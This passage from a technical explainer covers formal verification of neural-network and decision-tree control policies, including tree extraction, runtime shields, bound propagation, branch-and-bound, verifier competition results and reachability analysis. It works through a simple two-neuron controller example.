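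An outside tester may not see the weights. Test runs still give a statistical bound, but a guarantee for every state also requires information about how the policy behaves between the tested states. Suppose a tester queries the two-neuron policy at 99 points between −4.9 and 4.9, spaced 0.1 apart. Another network could give the same 99 answers and still push the wrong way at 4.85, sending the machine to 6.82 and causing a crash three steps later. Now suppose the vendor guarantees a Lipschitz constant of 0.5, meaning that the action never changes by more than 0.5 per unit of distance. Every state in the range is within 0.05 of a query, so the tester knows its action to within 0.025. That is accurate enough to prove that the machine never leaves the range. The number of queries grows quickly with the number of state variables, and four variables at the same spacing would take 96 million.

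If the environment has finitely many states, a tool can query the network in every relevant one. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) names two tools, COOL-MC and VERINTER, that build a model of the closed loop this way for single agents.

When the dynamics are unknown, nobody can guarantee how a whole run will go, even if the policy is easy to read. Marzari and colleagues point out that a verifier can still prove facts about single decisions, such as that a robot never chooses "forward" when its sensors report an obstacle directly ahead. For the machine, a verifier can prove that the network pushes back with full strength from every distance above 2. But from 4.5, that push saves the machine under its normal load and not under the heavier one.

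### Unreadable does not mean unprovable

Zhu and colleagues write that strong claims about a network's correctness are hard to prove because its neurons and weights are far removed from the controller's purpose. But verification does not require knowing what each neuron is for. A ReLU network is made up of linear pieces, one for each combination of active and inactive neurons that can occur, and on each piece the output is a simple formula. The two-neuron policy has three pieces, and the proof in the first section covered them one at a time.

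The difficulty is the amount of computation. Each added neuron can double the number of combinations, and Marzari and colleagues note that even checking a single decision over a range of inputs is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Checking whole runs is harder still, and Zhu and colleagues found the leading verifiers of the time ineffective for runs of unlimited length with complex dynamics.

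*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes an experiment in which a large language model directly reads and writes the weights of small policy networks to follow a plain-language specification. Because language models make mistakes, a model checker, a program that explores every reachable state of a finite model, checks the result. Its verdict does not depend on whether any human or machine understood the weights correctly. For a complex requirement about fuel reserves, the process produced a policy that met the requirement in all six runs.

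Conversely, a readable rule can be unsafe. The rule "Push back with half the distance, up to a strength of 1" is easy to read, but the machine still crashes from 5.1. A reader can't tell from the rule alone that the dividing line is at 5, because that line comes from the growth factor and the limit on the motor.

A person who can read a policy may notice a fault that nobody thought to rule out, whereas a proof covers only the written specification. For example, a proof that a CoinRun agent never touches an enemy would not have shown that the agent ignores the coin, but a readable rule might have.

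### Turning a network into a decision tree

One remedy is to replace the network with something easier to check. VIPER, the algorithm that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) present in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, produces a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the state and ends in an action. Good trees are hard to learn by trial and error. On cart-pole, a standard task in which a moving cart must keep a pole upright, an existing tree-learning method scored only 104 out of 200 after 200,000 runs. VIPER therefore uses a trained network as a teacher:

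1. Run the network and record each visited state together with the network's action.
2. Give each state a weight that measures how much a mistake there would cost. The weight is the return from following the network minus the return from taking the worst action once and then following the network.
3. Draw a sample from the records in proportion to the weights, and fit a tree to it with a standard algorithm.
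4. Run the tree, label the states it visits with the network's actions, add them to the records and return to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the best tree.

Step 4 matters because the tree's small mistakes lead it to states that the network never visits, and the tree has to learn what to do there too.

To see how the weights work, suppose the two-neuron machine earns one point for each step within the limit, in runs of 200 steps. At x = 0.5, even the worst push only moves it to 1.6, from where it recovers, so the weight is 200 − 200 = 0. At 4.9, a full push in the wrong direction leads to a crash on the fourth step, so the weight is 200 − 3 = 197. The tree can be small because it only has to copy the network closely where a mistake would lose many points. For a perfect score in the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes, while the same approach without weights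 needed 7,967.

A decision tree with a fixed action at each leaf divides the state space into boxes with one action each. If the dynamics are piecewise linear, the closed loop can be written as a set of linear inequalities, and a solver can search for a run that violates the specification. If no such run exists, the specification holds.

| Task | Size of tree | Score | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
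| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | 21 of 21 | How far the state can shift before the action changes, at five states |
| Simplified Pong | 31 nodes | 250 of 250 | A losing start; after a repair, proof that the tree never loses |
| Cart-pole | 3 nodes are enough | 200 of 200 | The pole stays up for the first 10 steps, with approximate dynamics |
| Half-cheetah (simulated running) | 9,757 nodes | 4,014 (network: 4,189) | Not attempted |

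In simplified Pong, the 31-node tree had a perfect score, but the solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and may miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that position, so the extraction had introduced the error. Because the tree was readable, the fault was easy to repair once the solver had found it. Bastani and colleagues identified the bad action and added a node to correct it. They then proved that the corrected tree never loses, by showing that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps.

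No dynamics model was available for Atari Pong, so the check covered only robustness, meaning how far the state can shift without changing the action. This took under three seconds per state. With a neural policy, Reluplex, an early network verifier, took 12 to 649 seconds on four of the same states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

The half-cheetah tree scored only 4% less than its network, but it has 9,757 nodes, too many for anyone to follow in their head. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that with deep VIPER trees in general, a person can always trace the rules that led to an action but cannot do the computation unaided. Some networks also cannot be approximated well by a tree, and according to *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021), the policy extracted from them performs poorly.

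### Longer proofs for trees

Ten steps are a small part of a cart-pole run. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) used VIPER to extract 21 decision trees for cart-pole and tried to verify them for 200 steps. None passed, and they found actual failing runs for 20 of them. One tree with a near-perfect average return failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starts. A test of 1,000 such runs would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding a failure.

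VESPA uses the verifier's counterexamples for training. It tracks all possible states forward from the start region as a collection of boxes until a box leaves the safe set. It then traces that box back, by ten steps on cart-pole, and starts half of the new training runs there. Finally, it verifies the retrained tree and repeats the process if necessary.

On a mountain-car task, in which a weak car has to swing its way out of a valley, repeatedly checking a decision tree and retraining it from the counterexamples produced a tree that provably reaches the goal within 200 steps from every permitted start in 53 of 60 attempts. The same loop with ordinary training starts succeeded in 46, so much of the benefit comes from the repeated checking and retraining, and the counterexamples add a moderate amount. On cart-pole, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but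 no tree reached 200, and the average return fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. The verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 cart-pole attempts, although the trees had a depth of only seven. A readable policy therefore makes verification less computationally demanding, but it can still be too demanding to complete. The method also requires known dynamics.

Farooq and Iqbal used trees to check networks without replacing them. The networks control teams of five to seven simulated drones that exchange messages. The trees, with about 1,800 internal nodes each, chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of the states set aside for comparison. A model checker then calculated a collision probability of 0.3%, below the limit of 1%, and found that the trees met 16 of 18 requirements.

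The trees and the networks choose different actions in the remaining 2.1% of cases, or about four times per drone in a run of 200 steps, so a result about the trees does not automatically hold for the networks. To support extending the result to the networks, Farooq and Iqbal simulated them and found that the safety probabilities differed by less than 0.6 percentage points. These simulations provide the same kind of statistical evidence as any other test.

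### A simple program that guards the network

Zhu and colleagues avoid this gap by leaving the network in control and running a verified program beside it. The engineer supplies a sketch of the program, a formula with unknown numbers. For a pendulum, the sketch sets the push to θ₁ times the angle plus θ₂ times the angular velocity. A random search chooses the numbers so that the program acts like the network in simulated runs, with a large penalty for reaching unsafe states. In one version of the task, it found θ₁ = −12.05 and θ₂ = −5.87.

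A solver then searches for an invariant set, which the program never leaves once inside. The set consists of the states where a polynomial E is at most zero. E must be at most zero at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and never increase from one step to the next. E therefore stays at or below zero throughout every run, so no run reaches an unsafe state.

If the solver finds no polynomial that proves the program safe, the program may still be safe, because the method is incomplete. The algorithm halves the region of starting states around a chosen point and tries again until it has a program and an invariant set. It then looks for a starting state outside that set, treats it as a counterexample and builds another program for it. Once the sets cover all starting states, the algorithm joins the programs with if-then conditions. For a pendulum that had to stay within 23 degrees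 of upright, the combined program had three branches.

At run time, the program and its invariant set act as a shield. The dynamics model predicts the state that the network's action would lead to. If that state is in the invariant set, the system takes the action. Otherwise, it takes the program's action instead.

For the two-neuron machine, a suitable program is u = −0.2x. The next distance is 1.2x − 0.2x = x, so the machine stays where it is. The polynomial E(x) = x² − 4.9² meets all three conditions for starting distances up to 4.9. This program prevents a crash but never brings the machine closer to the target. The two-neuron network always keeps the machine inside the invariant set, so the guard never intervenes and the machine converges to 0 as before. If another network proposed no push at 4.9, the guard would push with −0.98 instead and hold the machine there.

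Zhu and colleagues tested the method on 15 simulated control tasks, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. On eight of them the unguarded networks failed, between 8 and 371 times, and the guard prevented every failure. Five of these tasks show the range of results:

| Task | State variables | Failures without guard | Interventions by guard | Average steps to settle, guarded network | Average steps to settle, program alone |
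|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 65 | 44 | 59 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 681 | 1,913 |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 236 | 146 | 514 |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 39 | 55 |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 694 | 1,135 |

The program alone was slower on all 15 tasks, which is the main reason to keep the network. The guard added between 2% and 21% to the running time. It was least efficient on the oscillator, where about a quarter of its interventions were unnecessary.

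The search for an invariant set limits how large a system the method can handle. With polynomials of degree 2, the solver found no invariant set for the pendulum or the self-driving car within two hours, but with degree 4 it took less than half a minute. For the eight-car platoon, the search with degree 8 took more than two hours. The algorithm is also not guaranteed to finish.

When the researchers made the pendulum 0.3 kg heavier, a network trained on the lighter one failed 77 times in 1,000 runs. They computed a new guard in under ten minutes without retraining the network. But someone has to notice such a change and add it to the model.

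*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses this framework among methods for interpretable policies. The pendulum program's actions are one-line formulas, but each condition for choosing between them is a polynomial with thirteen terms. The guarantee comes from the invariant set and does not depend on whether anyone can read the program.

Newer work has made readable policies easier to produce, but a readable policy is not automatically safer. Siboni and colleagues had a language model write Python controllers for hot steel rolling and improve them with feedback from a simulator. The best single controller stalled under operating conditions outside those used in the search. Under those conditions, a small set of controllers, with one selected for each job, did better. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) found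 that more interpretable policies do not necessarily perform worse, and that no type of policy offers the best trade-off between interpretability and performance on every task. It also notes that interpretability has no clear definition. *DiPRL* (2026), which learns programs as policies, leaves open whether its programs are easier to understand.

### Repair without a dynamics model

VIPER's safety proofs, VESPA and the guarding program all need a model of the system's dynamics. Yu and colleagues ask what engineers can do if they can run the system but have no equations for it. They start with two neural networks that an existing method has trained together, a policy and a barrier function. The barrier function is meant to certify that the policy is safe. It must be at least zero in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state, and a condition on its rate of change must keep it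 from falling below zero during a run. Training penalises violations of these conditions at sampled states, which makes violations rarer but does not show that the conditions hold everywhere.

The researchers therefore add a monitor that checks both safety and the certificate's conditions as the system runs. Suppose the barrier function for the two-neuron machine is 5 − |x|. In a run from 5.1, a monitor that checks only for crashes reacts at step 19, while one that also checks the certificate reacts immediately because the function is already negative. The method collects the flagged states, retrains both networks on them, and can repeat this until the monitor finds no more violations.

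In one test, a delivery drone had to avoid 1,024 other drones. The repair raised the share of time it spent outside the unsafe region from 93.99% to 99.13%. Retraining only on states where a collision had occurred gave 96.61%, so checking the certificate helped. After the repair, the drone was still in the unsafe region 0.87% of the time, or about one second in a two-minute flight. The condition on the barrier function's rate of change held 45% of the time before the repair and 91% afterwards, but a valid certificate must satisfy it in every state where the function is not negative. Yu and colleagues say that the method does not guarantee a correct policy, and that no method can do so in this setting without further assumptions about the dynamics.

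One such assumption is a limit on the slope of the system's dynamics, called a Lipschitz constant. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) computes a barrier function and a safe set from a known Lipschitz constant and recorded single steps of an otherwise unknown system. The constant extends each observation to nearby states, much as it did for the 99 queries. It can be larger than necessary, but it must not be too small. A constant estimated from data may be too small, because the steepest part of the dynamics may lie between the samples.

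Other methods assume a particular form for the equations. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey of certificates built from data, lists among the usual choices linear dynamics and dynamics in which the action enters linearly. If an engineer knows that the two-neuron machine follows next x = ax + bu exactly, two measurements are enough to find a and b. A step from x = 1 without a push ends at 1.2, so a = 1.2, and a step from 0 with a full push ends at 1, so b = 1. The proof for starts up to 4.9 then applies. But if the motor's strength dropped to 0.9 at distances above 4, both measurements would be the same and the machine would crash from 4.9.

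## Checking a trained network: single decisions and whole runs

Given a network's weights, a verifier can check single decisions and, if it also has a dynamics model, whole runs. To check a single decision, the verifier determines whether any input in a given set makes the network choose a forbidden action.

The robot from the previous section must never choose "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead. Its network scores each possible move, and the robot makes the one with the highest score. The engineer defines the input set as all sensor readings within a noise limit of that scene, and forbids any output in which "forward" scores highest. Marzari and colleagues point out that linear inequalities can express both conditions, so general-purpose network verifiers can check whether any input in the set produces a forbidden output.

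Suppose the engineer requires the two-neuron machine to push towards the target by at least 0.4 (u ≤ −0.4) whenever x is between 1 and 3. The requirement holds because the network's actions over this range run from −1 to −0.5, but a verifier has to prove that for all the infinitely many values of x in this range.

### Searching for a counterexample

One way to prove the requirement is to search for a violation and show that none exists. The program looks for an x between 1 and 3 with u > −0.4. Let z₁ = 0.5x + 1 and z₂ = 0.5x − 1 be the inputs of the two neurons, and h₁ and h₂ their outputs, so that u = 1 − h₁ + h₂. The first neuron is active throughout the range, since z₁ is at least 1.5. Its output is therefore 0.5x + 1, which leaves u = −0.5x + h₂. The second neuron may be active or inactive, and the program examines both cases:

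- If the neuron is inactive, h₂ = 0 and u = −0.5x. A value above −0.4 would need x below 0.8, which is outside the range.
- If the neuron is active, h₂ = 0.5x − 1 and u = −1, which is below −0.4.

Neither case contains a violation, so the requirement holds. If the engineer had asked for u ≤ −0.6, the first case would have produced a counterexample such as x = 1.1, where u = −0.55.

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017, made this kind of search practical for networks with a few hundred neurons. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex lets a neuron's output temporarily violate the ReLU formula and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a neuron into two cases only when repeated repairs fail, so it often avoids most of the splits. Its successor, Marabou, is still in use.

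Another approach hands the problem to a mixed-integer solver, a program that optimises a linear formula when some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. A switch a, which can only be 0 or 1, records whether the second neuron is active. Since z₂ lies between −0.5 and 0.5 here, four inequalities describe the neuron exactly:

h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ z₂, h₂ ≤ 0.5a, h₂ ≤ z₂ + 0.5(1 − a)

With a = 0, the first and third inequalities force h₂ to be 0. With a = 1, the second and fourth force h₂ to equal z₂. The solver then finds that the largest possible u is −0.5, which proves the requirement. Both kinds of solver are sound and complete, but the number of cases can make them very slow.

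### Computing bounds

A faster way is to compute an over-approximation of the outputs. If it contains no forbidden actions, the property holds; otherwise, the check is inconclusive.

The simplest version, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, one layer at a time. For x from 1 to 3, h₁ lies between 1.5 and 2.5 and h₂ between 0 and 0.5. The action u = 1 − h₁ + h₂ then lies between 1 − 2.5 + 0 = −1.5 and 1 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 0. Since 0 is greater than −0.4, this does not prove the requirement. The range is too wide because the calculation ignores that both neurons receive the same x. An action of 0 would need x = 1 in the first neuron and x = 3 in the second.

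Linear bound propagation keeps track of x. It encloses the bent ReLU curve of the second neuron between two straight lines:

αz₂ ≤ h₂ ≤ 0.5z₂ + 0.25

The upper line joins the two ends of the curve, at z₂ = −0.5 and z₂ = 0.5. It is also what remains of the mixed-integer description if the switch a may take any value between 0 and 1. The lower line is valid for any slope α from 0 to 1. Substituting z₂ = 0.5x − 1 into u = −0.5x + h₂ gives

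−0.5x + α(0.5x − 1) ≤ u ≤ −0.25x − 0.25

The right-hand side is largest at x = 1, where it equals −0.5, so a single pass proves the requirement. With α = 0, the left-hand side falls to −1.5 at x = 3, no better than the interval method. With α = 1, it equals −1 everywhere, which is the true minimum. Every choice of α gives a correct bound, so a program can adjust the slopes by trial and error without invalidating the proof. α-CROWN does this with the gradient techniques used to train networks. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes such linear bounds as the basis of today's leading network verifiers.

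### Branch-and-bound

When the bounds are too loose, the verifier can split the problem and compute new bounds for each part. If an engineer uses only intervals on the machine, a split at x = 2 is enough:

| Range of x | Interval for u | Is u ≤ −0.4 proved? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | −1.5 to 0 | No |
| 1 to 2 | −1 to −0.5 | Yes |
| 2 to 3 | −1.5 to −0.5 | Yes |

This procedure is called branch-and-bound. The verifier keeps a list of unsolved parts, takes one, and computes its bounds. If the bounds prove the property there, the verifier drops the part. If it finds a counterexample, it reports the counterexample and stops. Otherwise, it splits the part in two and puts both halves back on the list. When the list is empty, the property holds everywhere. Graphics processors can compute the bounds of thousands of parts at once.

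A verifier can split the range of an input, as in the table, or it can split a neuron into an active and an inactive case. Splitting inputs works well when there are few of them, but halving the range of each of 20 inputs produces about a million parts. Splitting a neuron can leave the bounds too loose, because plain bound propagation can't use the limits that each case puts on the input. In the inactive case, u = −0.5x, and the neuron is inactive only up to x = 2, so the true minimum is −1. Plain bound propagation still uses the full range from 1 to 3 and gives a minimum of −1.5.

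β-CROWN includes the condition in the bound. In the inactive case, z₂ is zero or negative, so adding βz₂ with a positive β cannot raise the estimate, and u ≥ −0.5x + β(0.5x − 1) is still a correct bound. With β = 1, the bound is −1 for every x, which is exact. As with α, the program searches for the best β by gradient methods.

### Why some cases stay slow

If thirty neurons can each be active or inactive, there are up to about a billion cases. Good bounds usually rule out most of them early, but the problem is still NP-hard in general.

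A set of test problems by Edoardo Manino shows why. The problems are based on 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Manino converts each list into a network with one hidden layer and an input between 0 and 1 for every variable. Half of the network calculates whether the conditions hold, and the other half produces a positive second output unless every input is exactly 0 or 1. The conditions have a solution exactly when some input gives a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0, so a verifier that determines whether such an input exists has solved the 3-SAT problem.

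With v variables and c conditions, the network needs only c + 2v hidden neurons, so it is not much larger than the original problem. If 3-SAT needed exponential time, as the exponential time hypothesis proposed, then network verification would also need it in the worst case. An AI system refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, so lower bounds that rest on it are no longer supported. Network verification is still NP-hard, because that result does not depend on the hypothesis. The refutation does not settle whether a polynomial-time method exists, and a running time that grows more slowly than exponentially can still be far too long for a large network.

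### ACAS Xu and the annual competition

The best-known test problem for verifiers is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that choose turn advisories to help an aircraft avoid a collision. Engineers first computed a large table of scores for the possible situations, then trained the networks to reproduce it in much less memory. Papers often group these networks with reinforcement learning policies, although they did not learn by trial and error. Each network has five inputs, 300 ReLU neurons in six layers, and five outputs, which are the scores for the five advisories. The advisory with the lowest score is selected.

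Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Four apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 checks. In the original experiments, a check took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the competition now allows 116 seconds per check.

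VNN-COMP runs verifiers from different groups on the same problems. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. In 2025 the main track had 16 sets of problems and seven tools. α,β-CROWN won with 1,567 of 1,600 possible points, solving 2,575 problems (1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples). It combines branch-and-bound with adjustable parameters α and β, and uses a mixed-integer solver for smaller networks. NeuralSAT, which uses a search strategy from logic solvers, came second with 2,437 problems solved. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on the same design, which combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound and runs on graphics processors.

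The last-placed tool, SobolBox, shows why soundness matters. It evaluates the network at many well-spread inputs, refines the most extreme outputs it finds, and declares the property true if none of them violates it. It declared 1,122 properties true, the third-highest count, but 55 of its answers in the main track were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT had five such answers, a tool called CORA had two, and the other four tools had none.

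The largest network in the 2025 competition, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters. Some of the properties checked on it involved changes to only one pixel, so size alone is a poor measure of difficulty. Marzari and colleagues compared verifiers on small reinforcement learning policies trained for cart-pole, a lunar lander and an aircraft that joins a formation. Many of the tools perform about equally well on ACAS Xu, but on these policies bound propagation outperformed exact solvers as the number of checks grew.

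### Finding all the unsafe inputs

A counterexample is only one bad input, so an engineer who wants to repair a policy would rather know the whole region where it goes wrong. If the machine had to push with at least 0.4 for every x from 0 to 3, the unsafe region would be all x below 0.8, or 27% of the range. The engineer can then collect more training data in that region or have another controller take over there.

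Computing the region exactly is harder than finding one violation. It is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic problem. On VCAS, networks that advise aircraft to climb or descend, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. The approximate methods that Marzari and colleagues compare were hundreds to thousands of times faster, but they found only part of the region:

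| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 90.8% in 12.8 s | 90.5% in 0.65 s | 90.5% in 0.3 s |
| Cart-pole | 75.5% in 32 s | 76.5% in 2 s | 76.8% in 4.5 s |
| Lunar lander | 75.1% in 85 s | 76.5% in 12 s | 75.6% in 59 s |
| Formation flight | 78.7% in 656 s | 85.0% in 260 s | 90.1% in 66 s |

PREMAP had no approximation error in these tests. The two ProVe methods rely partly on sampling and had errors of up to 0.5%. All three missed between 9% and 25% of the unsafe region, so the engineer can't treat the unmarked inputs as safe. Other methods identify safe inputs by computing an outer limit, a set that contains every unsafe input and perhaps some safe ones. Everything outside this set is safe, but these methods are still limited to fairly small policies.

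### Safe decisions and collisions

A policy's runs may end badly even if most of its decisions pass a check. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, trained a simulated robot with seven algorithms. For many states, they computed a set that contains every action the policy could take if the sensor readings were off by a limited amount. They calculated the share of states where the whole set stayed within the safety margins.

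| Training method | States that passed | Runs with a collision | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 (no safety constraint) | 98.4% | 15.0% | not recorded |
| RCPO (limits the average cost) | 97.4% | 4.0% | 1.17 |
| VIA (limits the average cost of the worst runs) | 99.1% | 1.7% | 1.52 |

TD3 passed at more states than RCPO but collided almost four times as often. Even in the runs where TD3 collided, 85% of the states passed. VIA, the method He and colleagues propose, did best on both measures, although RCPO had a lower average cost. A few bad decisions can cause a collision, depending on where the robot is and how it moves, so the verifier has to include the dynamics to rule out collisions.

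### Reachable sets

The reachable set at step t contains every state that the closed loop can be in after t steps. Reachability analysis computes an over-approximation of this set for each step and checks whether it overlaps the unsafe states. If there is no overlap at any step, no run from the starting set reaches an unsafe state within the computed number of steps.

A program that treats the state and the action as independent can include combinations that never occur. If the two-neuron machine starts at a position x between 1 and 3, its next position is 0.7x up to x = 2 and 1.2x − 1 above that, so the true range after one step is 0.7 to 2.6. A program that computes the exact range of actions, −1 to −0.5, and adds it to the range of 1.2x, which is 1.2 to 3.6, gets 0.2 to 3.1. To reach 0.2, the machine would have to start at 1 and push with full strength, an action of −1, but the network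 does that only from x = 2 upwards.

The error grows because each step starts from the enlarged set of the previous one:

| Step | True set | State and action treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| 1 | 0.70 to 2.60 | 0.20 to 3.10 |
| 2 | 0.49 to 2.12 | −0.76 to 3.62 |
| 3 | 0.34 to 1.54 | −1.91 to 4.72 |
| 4 | 0.24 to 1.08 | −3.29 to 6.62 |
| 5 | 0.17 to 0.76 | −4.95 to 8.95 |

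At step 5 the computed set extends past 8, so the program can't rule out a crash, although the machine is actually less than 0.8 from its target. The program had the exact range of actions at every step, so a tighter bound on the network's output would not have helped.

Linear bounds solve the problem because they express the action in terms of the state. With α = 0, they give −0.5x ≤ u ≤ −0.25x − 0.25. Adding 1.2x gives a next position between 0.7x and 0.95x − 0.25, and for x from 1 to 3 this is exactly 0.7 to 2.6. The best slope for the action alone was α = 1, but here it would give a looser lower limit of 0.2. A verifier should therefore choose its slopes for the closed loop, not for the network alone.

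With several state variables, the shape of the computed set matters too. Suppose the states fill a square and each step rotates them by 45 degrees. If the program stores each set as an upright box, the box becomes 1.41 times as wide with every step. After eight steps the states are back where they started, but the box is 16 times as wide. Engineers call this the wrapping effect. More flexible shapes reduce it but require more computation.

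### Results on whole runs

A second annual competition, ARCH-COMP, tests tools on closed loops. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 benchmarks. One tool, CORA, stores sets in a form that allows curved boundaries. Another, CROWN-Reach, combines the linear bounds of α,β-CROWN with polynomial approximations of the dynamics. The networks are much smaller than those in VNN-COMP, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Most of the controllers learned by imitating an existing one, but those for spacecraft docking and robot navigation were trained with reinforcement learning.

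These benchmarks describe motion in continuous time. *Closing the Loop* introduces CLIPPER, a verifier for discrete-time versions of the same problems. CLIPPER treats several steps of the closed loop as one large network. It encloses the nonlinear parts of the dynamics between linear bounds, as other verifiers do with a ReLU, so a single calculation can follow the state through both the controller and the dynamics.

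CLIPPER also extends branch-and-bound so that, besides neurons and starting states, it can split the set of states in the middle of a run, where the bounds have become loose. On two benchmarks with 96 parts each, splitting in the middle as well as at the start made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only at the start.

CLIPPER handled 10 of 12 test problems. It proved six of the eight true specifications and, as a test of speed, computed the reachable sets for the four false ones. CORA, the next best tool, handled eight problems. OvertPoly, an earlier verifier that uses mixed-integer solvers, took 562 seconds on a problem with an oscillating cart that CLIPPER solved in 0.7 seconds. CORA was faster than CLIPPER on three problems with turning vehicles, probably because CLIPPER stores its sets as axis-aligned boxes.

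| Benchmark | State variables | Continuous time, ARCH-COMP 2026 | Discrete time, CLIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | All four tools: proof in 0.1 to 3.2 s | Proof in 0.5 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | Three tools: proof in 7 to 11 s | Proof in 79 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | CORA: proof in 33 s; CROWN-Reach: 3,466 s | No result |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | No proof | No result |
| Single pendulum | 2 | Three tools: proof in 0.6 to 4 s | Specification is false |

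CLIPPER cannot verify the quadrotor, but some other tools can. CORA verified the continuous-time version in about half a minute, while CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting set into 1,024 parts to do so. JuliaReach could prove the specification only when the starting set was a hundred times smaller in each direction.

Spacecraft docking has only four state variables and simple dynamics, but no tool in either comparison has solved it. The specification sets a speed limit that depends on the craft's distance from the target, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear condition. Simulated runs look stable, but the sets that CORA computes grow without limit. JuliaReach succeeded when the range of starting speeds was halved.

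The table's two columns give different verdicts for the pendulum, although the controller is the same. In the continuous-time version, the pendulum moves smoothly and the controller updates its push every 0.05 seconds. Akinwande and colleagues follow the competition's discrete-time rule, which advances the motion in straight-line steps of 0.05 seconds, and some runs then violate the specification. The fourth ARCH-COMP tool, immrax, models the controller as reacting continuously and also found a violation. All the verdicts can be correct because each applies to a different model of the pendulum.

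### Working backwards from the crash

A verifier can also start from the unsafe states and work backward to the earlier states that lead to them. The machine crashes at the next step if 1.2x − 1 is greater than 8, so x must be above 7.5. To crash in two steps, x must be above 7.08, and to crash in three, above 6.74. As the number of steps grows, this limit approaches 5, the dividing line from the first section.

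Combining forward and backward analysis can give a proof when forward analysis alone fails. The crude forward calculation above could not rule out a crash at step 5. But backward analysis shows that such a crash requires a distance above 6.74 at step 2, and the crude forward set for step 2 only reaches 3.62, so a crash at step 5 is impossible.

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) automates this combination for nonlinear dynamics. The hard part is running the network in reverse, because many states can lead to the same action. The type of approximation also depends on the property being proved. To prove that a system avoids a crash, the verifier needs a set that contains every state from which a crash is possible, while a proof that the system reaches its goal needs a set of only states from which arrival is certain, even if it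 leaves some of them out.

### Runs of unlimited length

Reachability analysis usually covers a fixed number of steps. Bounded model checking does too. It joins k copies of the network and the dynamics, then uses a solver to check whether any run reaches an unsafe state within k steps. With a network of 300 neurons, checking ten steps already involves 3,000 neurons.

Engineers can use k-induction to prove that a property holds for runs of any length. They first prove that it holds for the first k steps from every permitted start. They then prove that whenever k consecutive states satisfy the property, the next state does too, whether or not a permitted start can lead to them. Together, the two proofs establish the property for every step.

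The second part often fails because it includes states that the system never visits. Suppose the machine starts at a distance of at most 4.9, and the property is that the distance never exceeds 8. With k = 1, the proof fails at x = 8, since the next state is 8.6. A larger k doesn't help, because a machine that starts just above 5 can stay below 8 for as many steps as we like and then exceed 8. The remedy is to prove the stronger property that the distance never exceeds 4.9, which passes with k = 1, as the first section showed, and implies the original one.

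An inductive argument can also prove that a system eventually reaches its goal, if some measure of distance keeps falling. For the machine, the distance falls by at least 0.02 per step while it is between 0.1 and 4.9, so it drops below 0.1 within about 240 steps. If the proof covers k steps at a time, the distance can rise temporarily, as long as it is lower by a fixed amount after k steps.

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, used k-induction to prove that a spacecraft always reaches its docking area, a square with sides of 0.7 metres. To make the proof possible, they changed the task and the training:

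- The craft starts within 5 metres of the target instead of 150.
- Each of the two hidden layers has 20 neurons instead of 256, and the neurons are ReLUs.
- The network receives only position and velocity, without the extra inputs for its speed and the current speed limit.
- The reward measures distance as the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances, which matches the quantity in the induction proof.

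Mandal and colleagues also tried several other methods on the same task, including forward and backward reachability, but none produced a guarantee. For the speed limit, they used a certificate related to Lyapunov functions, whose conditions a network verifier can check one step at a time. Their proofs apply to the easier task, not to the docking benchmark in ARCH-COMP, where the craft starts at least 70 metres away in each direction.

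### Training with the verifier in the loop

If a policy fails verification after training, the engineer has to train it again, with no assurance that the next attempt will pass. VESPA, described in the previous section, responds by feeding counterexamples back into the training of decision trees. Jin, Tian and colleagues, in *Trainify*, build verification into the training of neural networks:

1. Divide the state space into a small number of boxes.
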